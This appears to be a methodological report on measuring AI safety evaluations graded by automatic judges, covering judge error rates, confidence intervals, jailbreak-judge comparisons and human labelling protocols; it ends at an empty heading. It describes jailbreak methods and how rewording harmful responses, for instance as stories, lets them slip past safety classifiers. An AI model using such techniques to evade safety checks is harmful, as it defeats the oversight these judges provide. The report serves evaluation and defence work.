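# How to report AI safety results graded by an automatic judge

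## What an automatic judge measures

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model does something it should not do, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deceiving the person using it. Researchers send the model a set of prompts and publish the share of responses that broke a written standard. In most recent papers, an automatic judge, which is a language model or trained classifier, reads each response and decides whether it broke the standard. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) calls such judges standard in safety work and adds that they need checking.

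The published percentage is the share of responses that the judge flagged, but the reader wants the share that people applying the same standard would have flagged. These differ because judges make mistakes, and simple arithmetic gives the size of the difference.

### From prompts to a percentage

Researchers start with a standard, and a response that breaks it is a violation. They write the standard into a rubric, the instructions that the judge receives with each response. The judge then returns a verdict, often a single word. The percentage is the share of all responses that the judge flags as violations.

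Percentages from judges with different rubrics can measure different things, even if the judges make no mistakes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) prints its judge prompts in full. For HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the judge is given the request and the response and must answer "success" or "refusal", where success includes any response that "does not clearly refuse". *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts a response as harmful only if it gives concrete or usable information that materially assists the request, and counts broad discussion that nobody could act on as safe. A vague reply to a request for a bomb recipe would be a violation under the first rubric but safe under the second.

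Researchers use three kinds of judge. A keyword judge searches the response for stock refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a violation. A trained classifier, such as Meta's Llama Guard 2, learns from labelled examples to sort text into safe and unsafe. A general language model can also grade responses using a rubric in its prompt. Keyword judges need little computation but are often inaccurate. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared a keyword judge and GPT-4 with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 responses. Each missed 13.2% of the violations, but the keyword judge flagged 53.2% of the acceptable responses and GPT-4 only 4.8%. It is less clear whether classifiers or general models are more accurate. On 200 human-labelled responses in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human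 labels 93% of the time, Llama Guard 2 agreed 84.5% of the time, and the much newer Claude Sonnet 5 agreed 82% of the time.

Judges replaced human graders mainly because people are slow and expensive. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation is hard to scale to the sample sizes that reliable statistics need. The *Best Practice* guide (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) adds that automatic judges improve consistency, because the same grader can apply the same criteria to every model. In an early check, reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), a GPT-4 judge and human raters agreed well on whether a response was harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.792 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Most current practice nevertheless treats the judge's output as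 ground truth, according to *Noisy but Valid*.

The percentage goes by several names. When the prompts are attempts to get around a model's refusals, papers call it the attack success rate. Developers often report the complement, the percentage of responses that were safe. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the "safe completion rate" as its main metric for difficult prompts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) reports a "harmless response rate" of 96.34% ± 0.16% over 16 policy areas and seven languages, which means that 3.66% of responses facilitated harm.

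### Model A

In a hypothetical example, Model A gives one response to each of 500 prompts. People read all the responses and find 50 violations. An automatic judge grades the same responses and flags 90.

| | Violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Judge does not flag | 5 | 405 | 410 |
| Total | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The human decisions are the reference labels. Responses with both a reference label and a judge verdict form the calibration sample. In practice, this sample is a small part of the data, because the judge would be unnecessary if people labelled every response.

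The violation rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. The flagged rate is 90 out of 500, or 18%, and this is the number that goes into the paper.

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of violations that it flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags, here 45 of 450, or 10%. Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, here 0.80. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge whose verdicts carry no information has a J of 0.

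Precision is the share of flagged responses that are real violations. Here it is 45 of 90, or 50%, even though the judge agrees with the human labels on 450 of the 500 responses. A paper could truthfully report "90% agreement with human annotators" beside a violation rate nearly double the real one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of responses to adversarial attacks did only slightly better than chance on average, so this judge is not unusually bad.

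Papers differ on which class counts as positive, so readers who take formulas from the literature need to check. Feng and colleagues treat a failure as positive, as this report does. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) treats a correct response as positive, so its *q*₁ is one minus the FPR used here and its *q*₀ is the TPR.

### How the judge's errors enter the printed rate

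Flagged responses come from two places. Out of *N* responses, the number of violations is *N* times the violation rate, and the judge flags a share of them equal to its TPR. The rest are acceptable, and the judge flags a share of those equal to its FPR. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives the identity on which every later calculation rests:

flagged rate = violation rate × TPR + (1 − violation rate) × FPR

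For Model A, this is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. Solving the identity for the violation rate gives a corrected violation rate.

Collecting the terms differently gives a straight line:

flagged rate = FPR + J × violation rate

The line has slope J and starts at the FPR, so a model with no violations still gets a flagged rate of 10% from this judge. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses the slope to show that when a judge has the same error rates on two models, the difference between their flagged rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With this judge, models with violation rates of 10% and 20% would have flagged rates of 18% and 26%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.

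Whether the flagged rate is too high or too low depends on how common violations are. Subtracting the violation rate from both sides of the identity leaves false alarms minus misses:

flagged rate − violation rate = (1 − violation rate) × FPR − violation rate × (1 − TPR)

When violations are rare, nearly all responses are acceptable, and even a small FPR applied to so many of them outweighs the misses. When violations are common, few acceptable responses remain to produce false alarms, and misses pull the rate down. The same judge, with TPR 90% and FPR 10%, gives these results on sets of 500 responses:

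| Violation rate | False alarms | Misses | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 1 | 11.6% | 16% |
| 10% (Model A) | 45 | 5 | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 5 | 45 | 82% | 99% |

In every row the judge gets 50 responses wrong. When the true violation rate is 50%, the errors cancel and the reported rate is correct. Lee and colleagues derive the rate at which this happens, which in this report's terms is FPR ÷ (FPR + 1 − TPR). This rate varies from judge to judge. In their example, the judge misses 30% of violations and flags 10% of acceptable responses, so it overstates violation rates below 25% and understates those above.

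Even good judges have this problem. The one in *When Do Model Internals Help?* is among the best on record. When checked against 624 responses that one of the paper's authors labelled by hand, it flagged 2.3% of the acceptable responses and missed 0.8% of the harmful ones. More than half of that sample was harmful, and the judge flagged 59.1% of it, close to the true rate of 58.7%. With the same error rates, it would flag 4.3% of responses from a model whose true violation rate is 2%. The keyword judge that flagged 53.2% of acceptable responses would flag 57% of responses from a model whose true violation rate is 10%.

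Precision also changes from row to row, so it describes a judge poorly. TPR and FPR are each calculated within one class, so a change in the mix of responses does not by itself alter them, although they can still differ between models whose responses are harder or easier to grade. Collot and colleagues give an example from real safety data, with 1,000 responses and a violation rate of 8.3%. One judge had a TPR of 76% and an FPR of about 15%, and a second had 57% and 8%. The second judge agreed with the human labels more often (90% against 85%), and its flagged rate of 11.6% was closer to the true rate than the first judge's 19.6%. Collot and colleagues still prefer the first judge because its J is higher (0.61 against 0.49) and it preserves more of any real difference between models. That is a sound reason to choose it, but its uncorrected rate would mislead readers more.

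### What a confidence interval covers

Careful papers report an interval around the percentage. For yes-or-no scores, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual standard error, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With *p* = 0.18 and *n* = 500, Model A's interval runs from 14.6% to 21.4%, and the true rate of 10% is well below it. The formula is correct, but it accounts for only some of the ways the reported percentage can be wrong.

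The confidence interval correctly accounts for the choice of prompts, provided that the prompts are independent. Miller treats them as a random draw from a much larger population that the researchers could have used. Another draw of 500 would have produced a somewhat different rate, and the interval describes that spread. If a test set repeats the same request in several languages or jailbreak templates, the formula overstates how much information the set contains.

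Variation between runs is harder. A model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt, and a judge can grade the same response differently. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two OpenAI models which of two answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks, and found that on average 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the judge's own majority verdict. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero reduced these disagreements but did not eliminate them. The figure does not transfer directly to safety judges, because the answers were deliberately close in quality and picking a winner is a different task from applying a safety rubric.

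An ordinary confidence interval captures part of this variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes two sources of noise, sampling the prompts and sampling a response to each prompt, and shows that the total variance is the sum of the two variances. The spread of scores in a single run includes both, along with independent flips in the judge's verdicts. It does not include changes that shift many verdicts together, such as when a provider alters how it serves the judge model or a developer revises the grader. For this reason, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores from earlier system cards directly with its latest ones.

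Random errors do not cancel out in the average, either. If Model A's judge were always right except that chance reversed 10% of its verdicts, its TPR would be 90%, its FPR 10% and its expected flagged rate 18%, as before. A majority vote over repeated runs would then bring the rate down towards 10%. Repeated runs would not lower the rate if the judge flagged the same 45 acceptable responses every time, perhaps because it treats any mention of a drug as harmful help.

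Such fixed mistakes are the judge's systematic error, and they seem to matter more than the flips. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between three judge models as between ten runs of one judge. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), at the default settings, constant offsets between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of scores on MT-Bench, a set of general conversation tasks. Both results concern quality scores, and because they compare judges only with one another, they cannot reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

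An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for the judge's systematic error, because the formula treats every verdict as correct. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the raw share estimates the probability that the judge flags a response, which equals the violation rate for every model only if the judge is perfect. More data makes the interval more misleading, because it narrows around the judge's flag rate rather than the violation rate. With 50,000 responses instead of 500, Model A's interval would shrink to between 17.7% and 18.3%.

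A paper should therefore report uncertainty for both the rate at which the judge flags the model's responses and the judge's own error rates, since both are estimates. Papers often give no interval for the error rates, although these are usually estimated from far fewer responses. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* reports a 4.8% FPR for GPT-4, which corresponds to 3 false alarms among 62 acceptable responses. The 95% Wilson interval for 3 out of 62 runs from about 2% to 13%. By the identity, that is also the range of flagged rates to expect for a model that never commits a violation.

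## How judge errors have changed safety results

Since 2024, several groups have compared automatic judges with human labels, mostly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Some found agreement above 90%, while one found judges doing little better than guessing. Their results also show that the choice of judge can change an attack's measured success rate and how attacks rank against each other.

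### The same responses under different judges

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) graded the same 596 responses with the HarmBench classifier, a judge trained to recognise harmful answers, and with three small general models given a short rubric. The responses come from the classifier's validation set. Three people labelled each one, and the majority called 45% of them violations. The rates below are calculated from the precision and true positive rate (TPR) that Gao reports for each judge.

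| Judge | Flagged rate | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 97% | 16% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 65% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 6% | 1% |

The same text would give an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Part of this range comes from using small models with an untuned rubric, and Gao accepts that the rubric's wording may explain some of the misses. Even the two most accurate judges are 17 points apart, one above the human figure and the other below it.

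Other steps in an evaluation also add noise, though less than judge errors do. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) examine the whole process, from choosing prompts to judging responses, and argue that the accumulated noise can make it impossible to compare attacks fairly. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, sampling alone gives a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for its success rate. In their experiments, attack success rates ranged from 71% to 85% depending on implementation.

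A poor judge can also rank jailbreak methods in the wrong order. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, collected 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreak methods and had five people rate how fully each response complied with the harmful request. They rescaled the ratings from 0 to 1 and took the median. A keyword judge's scores averaged 0.48 higher than the human scores. Its ranking of the 17 methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. A researcher who used this judge to find the most effective jailbreak would tend to pick one of the weaker ones.

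Souly and colleagues say this happens because methods that get past a model's refusals also tend to make its answers worse, so many responses comply in tone but contain nothing useful. An earlier paper had reported a 43% attack success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak based on translation. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the responses were mostly empty or incoherent.

### The agreement reported in 2024

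Souly and colleagues also introduced a better judge, StrongREJECT, which comes in two versions. In one, a general language model uses a rubric to grade whether the response refused, how specific it was and how convincing it was. The other is a small model trained on the rubric version's scores. On the 1,361 responses, the rubric version differed from the human score by 0.077 on average and the trained version by 0.084. The HarmBench classifier, released at about the same time, differed by 0.090. All three ranked the jailbreak methods in nearly the same order as the human scores did, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.90.

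The HarmBench classifier also did well on its own validation set. In Gao's rerun, it was 90.1% accurate, and its verdicts matched the original stored predictions on 98.7% of responses.

These averages depend heavily on easy cases. When Souly and colleagues looked only at responses that people had scored above zero, the average error rose to 0.20 for the StrongREJECT rubric and 0.24 for the other two judges, roughly two and a half to three times the overall figure. Refusals and useless answers are easier to grade, so a validation set with many of them will make a judge look accurate. Alloula, Licini and colleagues write in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) that researchers still rarely test judges on anything beyond agreement with humans on simple, static benchmarks.

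### Near-chance accuracy on responses to attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint later accepted by the machine learning conference ICML, tested judges on harder material. The team took 100 requests from HarmBench and used five attack methods, including GCG and BoN, against four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with four judges' verdicts.

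The main accuracy figures are based on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The preprint gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in its text and 53% in a caption. Accuracy varied with the model under attack. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model.

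When half the responses are violations, accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so an average accuracy of 53% to 57% corresponds to a J between 0.06 and 0.14. A judge with that J and the same error rates on both attacks would shrink a real difference of 20 points between them to between 1 and 3 points.

Changing the threshold would not have made the judges reliable. Some judges return a score, and researchers choose the value above which a response counts as a violation. The AUROC, which does not depend on that threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. For JailJudge, a judge built for jailbreaks, the AUROC on responses from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack.

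Judge errors changed which attack looked strongest. Multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the expected share of false alarms, made several attacks look much less effective. In the paper's main example, BoN had the highest attack success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

Standard evaluations make this problem worse by counting an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the responses the attack produced. If its mistakes were independent, a judge with a false positive rate of 10% would flag at least one of 20 acceptable responses 88% of the time. An attack that produces many responses can therefore score highly without producing any violations. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

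Correcting for precision is only a partial fix, because it doesn't add back the violations the judge missed. For Model A, it gives 18% × 50% = 9%, one point below the true rate. In Gao's data, it lowers the HarmBench classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%, but it leaves Qwen2.5-7B at 8%. BoN's drop is good evidence that many of its successes were false alarms. The corrected ranking of the attacks is less certain, since judges may miss more violations from some attacks than others.

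The paper also reports that people did not rate responses as more harmful after more rounds of attack optimisation. The team suggests that the attacks may be exploiting noise in the judges. This evidence is weaker because, as the paper acknowledges, the team's selection of responses probably raised the level of harm at the start.

### Wording and style

Judges can lose accuracy on new data because their verdicts depend partly on how a response is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested this with 100 responses, half of them harmful according to the majority of three annotators. They used a language model to rewrite each response as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story, while keeping its meaning. New human labels agreed with the originals at least 99% of the time. Four judges then graded every version, and the stories caused the most trouble:

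| Judge | Violations missed out of 50, original | As stories | Flagged rate, original | As stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 55% | 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 30% | 17% |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 55% | 47% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 54% | 58% |

The true violation rate was 50% throughout. Under the HarmBench classifier, the share of violations missed rose by 24 percentage points and the share of responses flagged fell by 16 points, although the content had not changed. A model that tends to answer in narrative form would look safer than it is under three of these four judges.

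This was the largest effect of the three styles, but the sample was small. The 95% Wilson interval for the classifier's miss rate runs from about 6% to 24% on the original responses and from 24% to 50% on the stories, so the increase could be much smaller or larger than 0.24. Turning the responses into bulleted lists changed each judge's number of misses by at most one.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (*Safer or Luckier?*, 2025) found that apologetic wording has a similar effect. They showed 11 judges pairs of answers and asked which was safer. In one test, the answers were identical except that one opened with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic answer, with a net preference of up to 98%. Command R Plus was nearly unaffected, and Command R preferred the answer without the apology. In a more realistic test, the answers came from two different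 models, and adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points.

The explanation for these results matters more than the numbers, which do not carry over to a current safety judge because these judges date from 2023 and 2024 and chose between two answers instead of grading one. Models often apologise when they refuse, so in most human-labelled data an apology goes together with a safe response. A judge that had learned only to recognise apologies would agree well with those labels but fail on data where apologies and safe responses do not go together. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that the judges closest to human opinion were not necessarily the least sensitive to wording, and that larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

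### Why the same judge scores 90% and 45%

Not all recent results are as poor as those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two human-labelled sets and found that several agreed closely with people. Both papers included the HarmBench classifier, as did Gao and Eiras and colleagues, which makes it possible to follow one judge across different data:

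| Human-labelled responses | Study | Accuracy of the HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own validation set, 596 responses | Gao | 90% |
| JailbreakQR, 400 responses, refusals included | Mu | 88% |
| JailbreakBench sample, 100 responses | Eiras and colleagues | 83% |
| The same sample rewritten as stories | Eiras and colleagues | 75% |
| Direct requests to the larger Gemma model | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 58% |
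| Direct requests to Llama-3.1-8B | *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 45% |

The judge's age cannot explain this range, so the difference must come from the responses and their labels. One possible cause is the proportion of refusals. A judge that recognises every refusal but guesses on everything else would be right 80% of the time if 60% of the responses were refusals, and 50% of the time if none were.

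Refusals are only part of the explanation, though. Mu's second set, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses, none of them refusals, of which people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The StrongREJECT rubric reached 93.0% accuracy on it. A judge that never flagged anything would score 78%, so accuracy overstates how well every judge does on this set, but the rubric's other figures are good too. Mu's results imply that it caught about 65 of the 73 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged about 15 of the other 257 responses, which gives a J of about 0.83.

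Other judges did worse on this set in ways that the flagged rate would not show. A judge using the prompt from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, flagged about 85 of the 330 responses (26%), close to the human rate of 22%. But about 30 of those flags were false alarms, and the judge missed about 18 violations. Its accuracy was 85.5%, but its precision was 64.7%.

The more important cause is probably how *A Coin Flip for Safety* chose its responses. People labelled only those that the trained version of StrongREJECT had already flagged, so that judge had wrongly flagged every harmless response in the study. If judges tend to misjudge the same responses, the HarmBench classifier's FPR on such a set will be far higher than the 16% in Gao's data. The selection also means that the study cannot show how many violations StrongREJECT missed.

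The equal split between harmful and harmless responses also affects the accuracy figure, but it cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of each. The team's choice of cutoff between harmful and harmless does not seem to explain the result either, because they found no consistent relationship between judge scores and the full scale of human ratings for Llama-3.1-8B.

The near-chance figures therefore apply to responses that had already got past one judge, with equal numbers in the two classes, so they don't estimate how often judges err on everything a model writes. The figures from Mu and Gao are a better guide for a typical test set with many plain refusals. The hard cases still matter for an attack success rate because it is based on the number of flagged responses, and a few doubtful ones can make up most of that number on a robust model.

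The March preprint gives the wrong percentages for its two classes. It reports 1,437 of the 6,642 labels as 78%, but they are 22%. The precision of the StrongREJECT classifier on these responses depends on that split, so readers who reuse the numbers need to calculate precision from the counts.

### Errors that judges share

Researchers often try to make grading more reliable by taking a majority vote among several judges. This works if the judges make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that they often make the same ones.

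For each of the 100 requests, the team measured how closely the judges agreed and how often they were right. The judges were not reliably more accurate on requests where they agreed more, and on several requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Their average scores did not clearly correlate with the human ratings either.

For each judge, the team then looked at the responses that all the other judges had graded wrongly. If the judges erred independently, each would be as accurate on these responses as on the whole set. But judges that were right on 51% to 59% of the whole set were right on only 17% to 30% of these.

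This drop has two possible explanations. The judges might misread the same passages, perhaps because they learned from similar data, or they might both flag too many responses. To illustrate the second, suppose two judges each flag 90% of responses at random in a set that is half harmful. Each is right 50% of the time, but when one is wrong, usually because it flagged a harmless response, the other is right only 18% of the time. The paper's numbers do not distinguish between the two explanations, and the pre-selected responses make both more likely. In either case, a majority vote among such judges would repeat the error.

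Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had somewhat better results with juries. When they chose the members based on each model's known biases, the combined verdict was closer to human opinion and less sensitive to wording than a single judge's, though even the best jury was still sensitive to it. A jury can cancel errors that run in opposite directions, such as Command R's bias against apologies and GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards them, but most of the 11 judges favoured apologies.

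*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes avoiding shared errors by using requests that judges can handle. Its ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests out of 100 on which the judges did best, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. On a balanced set, 70% accuracy is still a J of only 0.40. Selecting requests this way also changes what the evaluation measures, because subtle harms are more likely to drop out than obvious ones. The paper warns that current evaluations may already favour harms that are easy for judges to classify.

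### Newer judges

Most of the judges in these studies are open models or commercial models released before 2026, and few papers have published human checks of newer ones. The available results do not show that the problem has gone away. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges that were state of the art at the time on four benchmarks covering safety, persuasion, misuse and the behaviour of AI agents. No judge was reliable on all four benchmarks, and changes in formatting, phrasing or length alone could cause failures.

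Mu's results are more encouraging. Five of the six judges used the same recent model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.8 without refusal training, so the differences between those five come mainly from their instructions. The best judge was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into smaller questions, scores the response on each one and combines the scores. It reached 92.3% accuracy on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on JailMeter-Eva, with FPRs of 5.8% and 3.9%. The JailbreakBench prompt, which asks for a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score (a combination of precision and TPR) on JailbreakQR. JailbreakQR comes from the same paper as JADES and may share its assumptions about what counts as a jailbreak, but JADES also performed best on JailMeter-Eva, which does not come from that paper.

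A newer model does not always agree more closely with human labels, as Claude Sonnet 5's result in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* showed. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini also made substantial errors in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of attacks that hide requests in symbolic encodings or images. Its agreement with human labels (kappa 0.68) was the highest among the judges that passed the study's usability checks, but it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless responses and missed 23% of harmful ones.

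With those error rates, gpt-5-mini would usually understate attack success, whereas the HarmBench classifier overstated it in Gao's data. The gpt-5-mini study reports a harmful rate of 50% for the calibration sample. Reading that as the share the judge flagged reproduces the reported kappa. If that reading is right, humans labeled (0.50 − 0.05)/0.72, or about 62%, of the sample harmful.

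## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

The same judge can overstate violations on one set of responses and understate them on another, so researchers cannot safely reuse its error rates from an earlier study. They need to have people label a sample of responses from their own study and compare those labels with the judge's verdicts. The TPR and FPR depend on the written standard, the people who applied it and the responses they labelled, so readers need to know all three to interpret the rates.

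### Writing down what counts as a violation

Harmful responses can be defined by a willingness standard or a usable-harm standard. Under a willingness standard, a response is a violation if the model tried to do what a harmful request asked, even if the result is useless. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, counted malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Under a usable-harm standard, a response is a violation only if it would help someone cause harm. Both are defensible. A willingness standard measures whether the model's refusal training worked, which matters because a model that writes broken malware may have a more capable successor whose malware runs. A usable-harm standard better measures the danger the model poses now.

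Model A shows how much this can matter. Suppose its 50 violations are responses that give usable help. In another 30 responses, the model tried to help but its instructions would fail, and the judge flagged 25 of these. The responses and verdicts are the same in both columns below:

| | Usable harm | Willingness |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 80 |
| Violation rate | 10% | 16% |
| Flagged rate | 18% | 18% |
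| TPR | 90% (45 of 50) | 88% (70 of 80) |
| FPR | 10% (45 of 450) | 5% (20 of 420) |

The judge overstates the violation rate by 8 points under the usable-harm standard and by 2 points under the willingness standard. A paper that labels for willingness but describes its result as the rate of dangerous answers would understate its judge's error. All other figures for Model A use the usable-harm standard and its 50 violations.

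If labellers use a scale, the standard also needs a cut-off. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* scored responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers partial compliance, such as relevant information with heavy caveats or missing steps. The paper reports that higher scores were progressively rarer, so level 3 was the most common harmful score, and moving the cut-off to 4 would have removed at least a third of the violations.

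Some responses fit no obvious category, and researchers should decide how to treat them before labelling starts. A model may refuse and then answer. An attack may produce garbled text, or the response may stop at the length limit before it reaches anything harmful. Under a usable-harm standard, garbled text is not a violation, but it should still count in the total, because leaving it out raises the violation rate of any attack that often produces it.

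Judges also sometimes refuse to grade a response or return a verdict that the researchers' software cannot read. If this had happened on 20 of the 410 responses that Model A's judge did not flag, the flagged rate would be 18% with those 20 counted as acceptable, 18.8% with them left out, and 22% with them counted as violations. Leaving such responses out is risky because the worst responses may be the most likely to make a judge refuse. Whatever rule the researchers choose, they should also apply it to the calibration sample, so that the measured TPR and FPR include its effects.

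### Choosing and preparing the labellers

The standard determines how much the labellers need to know. A careful person without special training can usually tell whether a model tried to help with a request, but only a chemist can tell whether a synthesis route would work. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, needed people who could assess medical advice for community health workers in Rwanda, so their six labellers were general practitioners from a district hospital, each with at least three years of clinical experience. A Rwandan health agency and the hospital chose them to represent the judgement of the country's frontline doctors.

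Preparing the labellers matters too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* required its hired labellers to pass a ten-example quiz before starting. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for another Rwandan study, has its doctors work through ten simulated cases during training so that they share a frame of reference. Disagreements during this practice often reveal gaps in the standard while the researchers can still fix them.

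Even good labellers make mistakes, and these distort the judge's measured TPR most when violations are rare. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 of its hired labellers' decisions and agreed with 95% of them. Suppose that labels on Model A's responses were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the judge's mistakes. Labellers would mark about 22 of the 450 acceptable responses as violations and miss two or three of the 50 real ones, leaving about 70 apparent violations. The judge would have flagged about 45 of these, so its measured TPR would be 64% instead of 90%. Its measured FPR would hardly change, at 10.5%.

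A majority vote of three people reduces this problem. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong only 0.7% of the time, and the measured TPR recovers to 85%. Researchers can get the same majority by having two people label every response and asking a third only when those two disagree. At this error rate, that takes about 2.1 labels per response instead of three.

The third person should settle disagreements between the human labellers, and should never review only the labels that contradict the judge. If researchers recheck only those labels, any change they make will raise the judge's measured accuracy, while labels that wrongly agree with the judge will stay uncorrected.

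Labellers should not see the judge's verdict, because they may defer to it. A batch of only flagged responses reveals the verdict, so researchers should mix flagged and unflagged responses in random order.

They should also hide which model wrote each response. In Williams and colleagues' study, the odds that a clinician gave a higher rating were 2.65 times as great when another clinician had written the answer. The judges' preference for answers from their own model family was weaker, with odds ratios of at most 1.66. Williams and colleagues treat the clinicians' preference as a bias, although some of it may reflect real differences in quality. Removing names takes almost no effort, although style can still identify an author.

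### How many people should label each response

With a fixed budget, more labels per response means fewer responses. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off with a simulator fitted to five sets of human ratings, including chatbot conversations rated for safety and online comments rated for toxicity. They used it to generate ratings from people and from two models, one that rated as people did and one that rated differently. They then looked for the smallest budget that could detect the difference between the models at the 5% significance level.

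The answer depended on how they scored the models. One measure, accuracy, compares a model's most common rating with the most common human rating. Another, total variation, compares the whole spread of ratings, so it treats a 6–4 split among people differently from a 10–0 split.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
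|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few to capture the range of human opinion, and that researchers often need more than ten to do so. For agreement with a majority vote, they say that adding items generally helps more than adding raters. TPR and FPR normally use a single label per response, so the accuracy columns are more relevant to them.

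Other studies differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when people rated each document once than when they rated half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible for the same budget. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that simulations can understate the number of raters needed if they ignore each rater's habits, such as being consistently strict. With one measure of error, tracking raters across items increased the best number of raters for the chatbot safety data from 40 to 100.

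These results do not transfer directly to measuring a judge. Pandita and colleagues asked whether a test could tell two models apart, and they have not checked their simulations against newly collected labels. A TPR is an absolute number, and labeling more responses does not remove the bias caused by wrong labels, as the drop from 90% to 64% showed.

The closest evidence comes from *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), which simulated choosing a judge from a set of candidates. Collecting three human ratings per item instead of one improved the choice more than any other change tested. With a single rating, the decision on an item differed from the decision of the whole population of raters 30% of the time. The simulation made every possible division of opinion equally likely, so this figure would be much lower on a test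 set full of plain refusals.

A reasonable default for a safety paper is to have two people label each response independently, and a third person label it if they disagree. Any remaining money is better spent on labeling more responses than on fourth and fifth opinions, unless people disagree widely on the subject. Researchers should keep each person's original label, because the final decisions alone don't show how often people disagreed.

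### What an error means when qualified people disagree

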